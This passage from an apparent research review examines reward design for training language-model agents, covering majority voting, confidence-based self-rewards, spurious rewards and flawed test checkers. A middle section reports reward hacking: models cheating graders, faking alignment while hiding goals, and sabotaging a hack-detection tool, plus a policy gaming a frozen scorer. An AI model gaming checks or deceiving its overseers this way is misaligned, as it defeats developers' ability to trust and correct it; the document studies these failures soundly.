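Suppose we add a second policy to the one in the example, and it gets six of eight attempts right and makes the shared mistake once. The right answer now has an average share of 0.5 and the mistake 0.375, so the joint majority is correct. If α is 0.5, right attempts get a reward of 0.75 and the shared mistake gets about 0.19, compared with 0 and 1 under the first policy's own vote. (The actual method also weights α by the probability each policy assigned to the words it wrote.) When confidence is low, the trainer leaves out some attempts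 that carry the majority answer, which limits the damage if that answer is wrong. After training, it merges the policies into a single model, so running the model takes no more resources than usual. Training with two policies needs about twice the memory.

The table gives the average share of correct attempts. The competition column covers six sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and an ensemble of two. The arithmetic column is for the smaller model and an ensemble of four.

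| Reward used in training | Competition mathematics | Synthetic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| Self-judge | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Frequency-based reward | 27.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best other self-reward | 35.3% | 60.4% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| Checker | 38.9% | 93.2% |

Tan and colleagues report that the ensemble scored 6.2% above the best earlier self-reward in the competition results and came within 3.6% of RLVR. These are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, the ensemble again beat every other self-reward but trailed RLVR by almost 22 percentage points.

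Most of the improvement came from pooling the policies' votes. On arithmetic, a plain majority vote across the ensemble reached 67.6%, about ten points more than a single policy's vote, and the blended reward and the selection of attempts added about four more. But the policies come from one model and can share its errors. On competition problems where the joint majority was wrong, the noise was still 50.5% after selection.

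Self-rewards also narrowed the range of problems the small model could solve, which the averages do not show. Before training, it solved 89.2% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts. This fell to 75.8% after training with the ensemble and 60.2% after training on its own majority vote, but rose to 95.5% after training with the checker. The drops would be expected if self-rewards make a policy settle on one answer per question, including questions it used to answer correctly only occasionally.

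The gap between self-rewarding and rewards based on reference answers varies a good deal by task. In another test, Tan and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen model on questions from many fields and evaluated it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects. Training with majority voting raised the model's score from 48.7% to 54.1%, close to the 56.4% it reached with rewards based on reference answers.

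All of these tasks have short answers that software can match, so votes can be counted. Two good research reports on the same question would never be identical, so an ensemble would have nothing to count unless something first judged which reports agree. A developer with open-ended tasks would more likely use a self-judge, and on competition mathematics the self-judge left the model worse than before training. The study also did not train agents on long tasks. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no training studies of how errors in checking agents' work affect what the agents learn.

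### Random and wrong rewards that improve a model

If a policy could improve only when its rewards were informative, training on coin flips should achieve nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it started at 49.4%:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
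|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, Shao and colleagues kept only questions where the model's majority answer was wrong and rewarded attempts that matched it. Training on this reward produced most of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Under the independence argument, it should have done severe harm, because the reward depends on the model and every majority answer was wrong.

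The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often, a method it already used. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and those solutions were correct far more often than the ones in plain prose. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%. Even without training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

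Random rewards push each attempt up as often as down, so it is harder to explain why they would favour that habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far one update can shift a word's probability. The limit is typically 20% of the word's current probability. A word at 0.05 therefore reaches the limit at 0.06, while a word at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible. As a result, common behaviour can grow more freely than rare behaviour. When the researchers removed clipping in their main runs, the gains disappeared.

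Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result from the same model, which often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. They also saw gains in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They argue that a random reward misdirects less of the update when most attempts are right. This helps explain why strong models stay stable under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

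Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, it completed none. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Formatting also accounted for part of the apparent gain on MATH-500, because even before training, the model did much better without the chat template in its prompts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to the model retrieving memorized answers.

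But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training and trained them on freshly generated arithmetic. With random rewards, one version that started at 13.5% gained 26.8 points on average, but the results were erratic. Four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and across twelve versions from the same phase of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising an earlier version from 2.5% to at least 61.5% in every run.

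In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with meaningless strings of tokens. With random rewards, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, accuracy hardly changed. It seems that a partly trained model can have an ability but use it unreliably, and that almost any training in the right setting may help the model use it more reliably. But a developer who uses random rewards needs correct answers to find out which runs succeeded.

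These findings rule out the claim that a model improves only if its rewards are accurate. They also weaken much of the evidence for self-rewarding, since a method that raises Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 may have done no more than random rewards would. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing every new reward with a random one and testing on problems written after the model's training data ended. The competition results of Tan and colleagues, where the ensemble came so close to the checker, rest on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and include MATH-500. The checker had by far its largest lead in their arithmetic experiment, which is the cleaner test because the problems were new and random rewards failed to improve the model.

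## Where rule-based rewards mislead, and where no rule can be written

In the arithmetic experiments, the checker was always right because a program generated every problem together with its answer. Few agent tasks have such a reliable checker. A programmer writes tests to catch the mistakes that seem likely, but a policy that makes thousands of attempts will also make mistakes the programmer did not foresee. The tests may accept wrong work or reject correct work. The policy may also pass the tests without doing the task, or do the task in a way that satisfies the tests but not the people who asked for it.

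### Tests that accept wrong work

Validation before training checks the tests against only two programs, the broken one and the reference fix. It doesn't show whether the tests will reject the many wrong fixes an agent might write.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in the hidden tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of GitHub issues. It used a language model to write extra tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, the benchmark had counted 345 wrong patches from various agents as correct.

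Weak tests do the most damage on hard tasks. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, and q the share of wrong attempts that pass anyway. If every right attempt passes, the share of rewarded attempts that are really right is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With q at 10%, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 2% | 17% |

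If 2% of attempts are right and the tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, five out of six rewards still go to wrong attempts. Training can still improve the policy, because right attempts are rewarded more often than wrong ones. But if one particular wrong fix always passes, the reward doesn't favor the right fix over it, and the policy will probably converge on whichever is easier to write.

### Tests that reject right work

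A test can also reject a correct solution by requiring something the task didn't specify. In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 of the better tasks as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of these, and *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked those 138 tasks because its models often failed them, so the share across all 500 is presumably lower.

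Suppose four of eight attempts fix a bug, but only two of them use the function name that the tests call. Those two get an advantage of +1.73, while the other two working fixes get −0.58, the same as the four broken attempts. The policy still moves towards working code on average, but it also learns to guess the reference author's naming habits, which doesn't help anyone else.

A builder who drops tasks that the model never solves would also drop this one if no attempt guessed the name, without learning whether the task was too hard or the test was unfair. In training, then, a false rejection mostly wastes a task, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that under-reward did less harm than over-reward.

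### Passing without doing the task

An agent that passes a weak test without fixing the bug has usually tried to fix it and failed. An agent that hacks the reward may instead interfere with the grading or write code that works only for the tests. Group-relative training strongly reinforces such exploits when they first appear on a hard task, because an exploit that succeeds while seven genuine attempts fail gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

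Hacking has occurred in leading models as well as in experiments with planted faults. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR tested a finished model, so the results don't show which part of its training taught it to cheat.

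*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) is the most detailed study of how hacking affects a model's other behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues began with a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described the exploits or by putting the information in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable.

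The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of behaviour that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. They also had it work on the code for a tool to detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

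Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied human-preference training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in many agent tasks. Preventing the hacking worked, and so did more varied safety training. A third effective remedy, which they call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

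This last result suggests that the harm came more from what the cheating implied to the model than from the cheating itself. A model that breaks the rules to get a reward may be learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Using an exploit that the prompt permits doesn't imply this.

The study used real environments, which makes it more convincing than one with toy tasks. But Anthropic supplied the knowledge of the exploits and selected the vulnerable environments, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. Later results are mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up the study at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the effect outside Anthropic's production setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only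 Setting* describes a model that learned to hack and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. It seemed to have learned little beyond seeking the reward where that was fairly easy.

The synthetic documents may explain the difference. They may have taught Anthropic's model to connect these exploits with bad behaviour before it used them. A model trained only by reinforcement learning would have had less reason to make the connection. Either way, the direct harm from hacking is well established, and the wider effect seems to depend on how the developer prepares and prompts the model.

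### Code that passes and still would not be merged

A checker can be accurate and secure and still measure only part of what people want. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers read the code and judged none of it ready to merge. It lacked its own tests or documentation, broke formatting rules, or was poorly written. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix code that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

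METR's earlier study covered only eighteen tasks and one model, which is now old. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR's March 2026 follow-up, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI agents, without having to act on their decisions. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the result for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human programmer normally gets comments and a second try.

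Both studies concern how to evaluate agents, but their findings also apply directly to training. A binary test reward gives a clean fix and a messy one the same score, so if both occur in a group, the update doesn't favour the clean one.

The same applies to how the agent works. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that an agent can pass every test even if it calls the same tool repeatedly, opens files that don't exist, or introduces a bug and later removes it. Those habits survive training because they hardly affect the final result. Conversely, an agent that follows good practice by first writing a short script to reproduce the bug gets 0 if it makes one small mistake at the end, the same score as an attempt with no method at all. Huang and colleagues therefore have another model use a rubric to choose between possible next steps, while still requiring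 the finished work to pass the tests.

Some of the reviewers' objections could become rules. A program can check formatting and count repeated tool calls. It is much harder to write a rule for whether the next programmer will understand the code, or whether a change fits how the rest of the project works. A checker that misses these qualities is still useful for software, but in some other kinds of work almost everything that matters is just as hard to put into a rule.

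### Tasks with no checker

A task can be extremely hard and still have a checker. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but if it is written in a formal language, a proof assistant can confirm every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls this the purest case of verification, because no model's opinion decides whether the result is correct. An open-ended task lacks a checker because nobody can state in advance, as fixed rules, what separates a good result from a bad one.

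Often no rule can be written because many different results would be acceptable. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that build small web applications from requests in ordinary language. Someone who asks for a budget planner could be happy with many different designs, so there is no reference to compare the result with. The request also leaves most of the criteria unstated. An application can have faults in its functions, its response to clicks and its appearance all at once, and most attempts succeed in some respects and fail in others. To combine all of this into one score, someone has to decide how much an ugly layout matters compared with a broken button.

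For other tasks, quality depends on how the work was done. Ding and colleagues note that a research report can read well yet depend on a weak comparison, a made-up citation, an experiment that nobody can repeat, or the best result from many undisclosed attempts. A grader that sees only the finished document will miss some of these problems. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new. The survey's second reader agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the novelty figure is approximate.

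Sometimes a good measure exists but its result comes too late. A plan for entering a new market can take years to succeed or fail, and by then the model that wrote it is long out of use. Even a physical experiment may not give a reliable answer quickly. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised questions about whether it had identified them correctly.

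In a negotiation, the information a rule would need is private. Suppose an agent sells a machine for $90,000, and the machine's owner would have accepted $80,000. If the buyer would have paid at most $92,000, the agent secured $10,000 of the $12,000 available, an excellent result. If the buyer would have paid up to $130,000, the agent secured only $10,000 of $50,000. The contract is identical in both cases, and the buyer has good reason not to disclose their highest price.

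| Task | What a program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | Links work, quoted passages exist, required sections are present | Whether the question was worth asking, the evidence fairly chosen and the conclusion sound |
| Plan | Dates and budget add up, no resource is booked twice | Whether the plan will work, and whether another would have worked better |
| Negotiation | The price is within the owner's limits | What the other side would have accepted |
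| Design | The page loads, the buttons respond | Whether people find it clear and pleasant |

Tasks that no rule can fully score usually still have partial checks, which developers can extend with rubrics. But the partial checks cover the least important part of the work. An agent rewarded only for working links and complete sections will learn to produce neat reports, whether or not their claims are correct.

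A simulation can remove some of these obstacles. In a simulated negotiation, the developer sets the most the buyer will pay, so they can compute exactly how well the seller did. The reward is then rule-based, but it measures success against a simulated buyer, and real buyers may behave differently.

### Do skills from checkable tasks carry over?

If training on checkable tasks also makes models better at open-ended ones, developers don't need a fallback reward for those open-ended tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that the leading companies are mainly betting on this happening. On this view, a model that practises on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments learns general habits, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It can then apply them to a business plan or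 a research question for which it never received a reward, and learn whatever else it needs from the documents and results it sees during the task.

The best recent evidence for this view is METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. These models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

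One of the hard-to-score tasks is to design a new evaluation of AI models, which METR's researchers then judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the best models have risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". But METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so an evaluation can presumably meet the bar without being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

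The year's progress is real, but it is weak evidence of transfer, because the companies did not train only on checkable tasks. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, both have their models grade their own open-ended work and use the grades as rewards. Better judgment may therefore come from skills carried over from programming, from rewards like these, or from larger models and better data. METR tests finished models, so it can't separate these causes. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects even the trend on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

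Other measurements suggest that progress is faster where checkers exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the same may not be true of work that is harder to verify. Progress had not accelerated on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setup, although it had too little earlier data to be confident. If that explanation is right, the gains may not carry over fully even between different kinds of technical work. In its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also limited its claim to work that can be checked, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

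Agents also do much better on benchmarks than in daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with time horizons estimated from general capability scores. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

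This gap is good evidence against reading benchmark results as forecasts of real work, but much weaker evidence about what causes the difference. OpenAI's figures do not fit very well with the explanation that skills fail to carry over to work without checkers, because the agents did worst at a kind of programming, where tests can check at least part of the result. Real work also has vaguer instructions and older, larger code than benchmarks do, and much of what an employee knows is not written down. Naam's ratios, too, rest on estimated horizons rather than METR tests of the same models.

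Patel's doubts start from computer use, where agents operate websites and ordinary programs. The results are easy to verify, since an order either went through or didn't, but he observes that progress has been much slower than in programming. He thinks this is because training needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as verifiable. Programming tasks are grindable because a developer can copy a code repository into a thousand identical containers and let a thousand agents try the same problem. If a thousand agents tried the same checkout on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. Patel expects fast progress once AI can build the copies itself.

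Computer use alone can't prove the point, because Patel mentions other likely causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the length of video, one hour of which fills about a million tokens. The arithmetic of group-relative training gives the general argument stronger support. If an agent can attempt a task only once, there is no group to compare the attempt with, and the advantage is always zero. Other algorithms can learn from single attempts, but they still need a great many of them. Reliably telling a strategy that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 12% takes about 3,800 trials of each. A sandbox can run that many with enough computing time, but nobody can found 3,800 companies under the same conditions or run the same election twice.

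So a clear outcome isn't enough to make a rule-based reward useful. An election, a court case and a day's trading all have objective results. Patel's examples therefore differ somewhat from a research report, which an agent can write a thousand times from the same starting point but which no program can grade. A self-reward or an external judge could help with the report, but would help much less with the election, because a judge who cannot observe the outcome has to guess it.

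Patel considers it an open empirical question whether training on grindable tasks will produce skill at the others. He doubts that such training will be enough on its own, citing a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skills do not fully carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, it is hard to see how they would carry over from office work in a sandbox to building a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of text a model can handle, not the kind of task. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* raised a related doubt in 2025. It predicted that companies would keep scaling up the existing methods, but said it was very unclear whether the new problems would teach models anything different in kind.

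The evidence on both sides of the disagreement comes from finished models, whose training mixed many kinds of reward. A developer could test the question more directly by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on checkable tasks alone and the other on a mixture that included open-ended tasks with a fallback reward. People would then compare the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

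Patel expects training with verifiable rewards to produce agents competent enough to start real work. He expects them to improve from there by learning on the job, rather than through more checkers or by grading themselves. One method he describes is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has gained experience over a long session teaches a copy of itself without that experience. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions word by word, so the method needs no reward for the outcome. However, the teacher must have learned the right things during the session. Patel imagines that in late 2027 a user will judge this at the end of a week's work by giving the agent a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

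## Rewards from the model's agreement with itself and its confidence

Human feedback is very sparse when it comes only at the end of a long task, and a single training step can contain hundreds of attempts, too many for people to read. For tasks without a checker, the easiest substitute is an intrinsic reward, which the trainer can compute from the attempts themselves. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards. They found that training usually improves the model at first and later ruins it, and they offer a mathematical explanation.

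### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the majority vote into a full training method called test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*), in which the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the answers.

The trainer counts the final answers, as in the earlier example of eight attempts, and treats the most frequent one as correct even if it has well under half the votes:

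r = 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer, otherwise 0

Zuo and colleagues generate 64 attempts for the vote and train on 32 of them to save computation. The rest is ordinary GRPO.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. This model also improved when trained with random rewards, so its results are weak evidence for voting. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 is more convincing, because Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards.

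At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of attempts. Even when that answer was wrong, most wrong attempts differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because reward accuracy can be high on a question even when the update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer. Suppose 8 of 64 attempts share a wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 52 give scattered wrong answers. The majority vote assigns the wrong reward to only 12 attempts, so the reward accuracy is 81%. But it rewards only the 8 attempts that share the wrong answer, and the 4 right ones get the same negative advantage as the scattered mistakes.

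Voting also works less well on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest.

### Entropy and self-certainty

The other intrinsic rewards ignore the final answer and measure confidence. Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) Those probabilities are the input. Entropy measures how widely they are spread:

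H = −Σ p log p

The entropy reward is the negative of the average entropy over the T words of an attempt:

r = −(1/T) Σ H

The result is at or below 0 and gets closer to 0 as the policy becomes more certain of each next word. Two variants use only the probabilities of the words the policy actually wrote. One averages the logarithms of these probabilities, and the other multiplies the probabilities.

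Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. If the vocabulary has V words and p(j) is the probability of word j at a given point in the attempt, then

r = −(1/(T·V)) Σ Σ log(V · p(j))

where the two sums run over all positions in the attempt and all words in the vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the two rewards for a single position are:

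| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 |

Negative entropy and self-certainty both rise as the policy becomes more confident. Entropy weights each word by its probability, so very unlikely words hardly affect it, while self-certainty weights all words equally and so mostly reflects how little probability the policy gives to the unlikely ones. Neither formula measures whether the chosen word leads to a correct result.

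Unlike votes, confidence scores almost never tie. When all attempts give the same answer, a confidence reward still ranks them, so training keeps pushing the policy towards more confidence.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the checker's score with self-certainty and trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with either the correct answers or a vote. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that the training did not cover, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with correct answers. They think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole line of reasoning and not only the result.

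They also tested whether it matters which copy of the model computes the confidence. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the policy found an exploit after about 100 steps. It added a second, already solved problem to its answer. This easy text raised the score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the policy scored itself as it changed, training stayed stable. Freezing the scorer seems mainly to have given the policy a fixed target to exploit, and it didn't make the scorer an independent judge.

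### Why the leading answer grows

He and colleagues explain what these rewards have in common, using the majority vote as their main case. They start from the usual objective, in which a penalty limits how far the policy moves from a reference policy:

maximise (expected reward) − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's attempts, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For a fixed reward r, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

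Under a vote, r is 1 for attempts with the leading answer and 0 for all others. Let p be the total probability of the leading answer. The multiplication turns p into p·e^(1/β) and leaves the remaining 1 − p unchanged. Dividing by the new total gives

p' = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

At the optimum, the odds of the leading answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way there, so after one step the probability lies between p and p'.

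With β = 1, a leading answer with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, and each ideal step multiplies those odds by about 2.72. The formula is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, but accuracy rises if it is right and falls if it is wrong. The last column of the table assumes the leading answer is wrong and the right answer starts with a probability of 30%.

| Ideal steps | Probability of the leading answer | Accuracy if it is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
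|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 2% |

In the last column, the right answer soon becomes too rare to recover. When 30% of attempts are right, a group of eight contains no right attempt 6% of the time. At 2.4%, the unrounded figure after three steps, this happens 82% of the time, so even a checker would seldom have a right attempt to reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "extinction window" for the period in which correct answers lose their majority and the reward stops being reliable.

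He and colleagues prove that if this process repeats, the probability of the initial leading answer converges to 1. The theorem assumes majority stability, meaning that the same answer wins every vote, and effective learning, meaning that every update makes that answer more likely. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition, that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. The gap between p and 1 then shrinks geometrically. If every step reached the optimum, each would eventually multiply the gap by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1. If each step covered only a tenth of the distance, the gap would shrink by about 6% per step.

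To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The leading answers started with between 7% and 15% of the attempts, never lost the lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. But most training uses far fewer attempts. One of these answers started with a 12.7% share, and an answer with that share would be missing from about a third of groups of eight attempts. With groups that small, chance may well decide which answer wins the first few votes and goes on to dominate.

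The derivation also differs from normal practice in that it resets the reference policy to the current one at every step, while trainers usually keep it fixed. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the policy in the example would settle at 80%, but the penalties used in practice are far too weak to hold it there. He et al. used no penalty by default and tried a β of 0.005, for which the bound is practically 1 after a single step. The worked example therefore shows the direction of training much better than its speed.

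The other rewards have a similar effect. For the entropy and probability rewards, He and colleagues give a proof sketch rather than a full theorem. They argue that attempts already likely under the policy get higher rewards, which makes them even more likely. They say self-certainty needs a separate analysis because a likely attempt doesn't always score higher on it than an unlikely one.

Even training on the vote can work better than the theorem suggests. If training only made a model repeat its initial leading answers, its average accuracy could never exceed the accuracy of its initial vote. On AMC, a set of somewhat easier competition problems, Zuo and colleagues' smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 percentage points above that limit. The leading answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions, which violates the first assumption. The theorem treats each question separately,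 but in a real model, training on one question also changes the answers to others.

### Rise and collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run based its reward on a vote among eight attempts, and the other used the correct answers. At first, the model trained on votes did as well as the other on three sets of competition problems, and at times better. Then its scores and the accuracy of the rewards fell, while the reward it earned from the vote kept rising.

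This decline began before the model had seen any problem twice (one pass through the problems takes about 270 steps in batches of 64), so repeated votes on the same question can't explain how it started. The policy must have learned something that carries over between problems, perhaps a way of answering that makes its attempts agree whatever the question is.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) considers whether the errors in a batch of votes have a component in common. If wrong votes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out, and the correct votes determine the overall update. If the errors share a direction, they add up. This would fit the early rise, when mistakes are scattered, and the later fall, when the policy has found a mistake that earns the reward on every question. But the paper also describes it as unsettled when training without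 correct answers works.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning four settings for each of the five rewards:

- Sampling temperature, which controls how random the attempts are, had a best value of 1.0 for the vote. Lower values made training unstable, and 1.2 kept it stable for longer but lowered its peak.
- With the smallest mini-batches, the trainer made many updates from rewards that were already out of date, and the vote-trained model collapsed within 20 steps.
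- A penalty for moving away from the reference policy delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.
- Using more attempts per question made things worse. With 32 attempts the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while with 8 or fewer it lasted the whole pass.

Surprisingly, a larger vote speeds up the sharpening. It measures the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer faster, whether or not it is correct. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

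The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying word probabilities favours short answers. Three words at 0.90 each give a product of 0.73, while ten words at 0.95 each give only 0.60, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward even though the policy gave each of its words a lower probability. The model's answers did become very brief. Entropy rewards use an average, which a model can lower by padding its answer. If 100 words of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 300 words of repetition at 0.02, the average drops to 0.14. Models trained on entropy rewards did fill their answers with repeated text.

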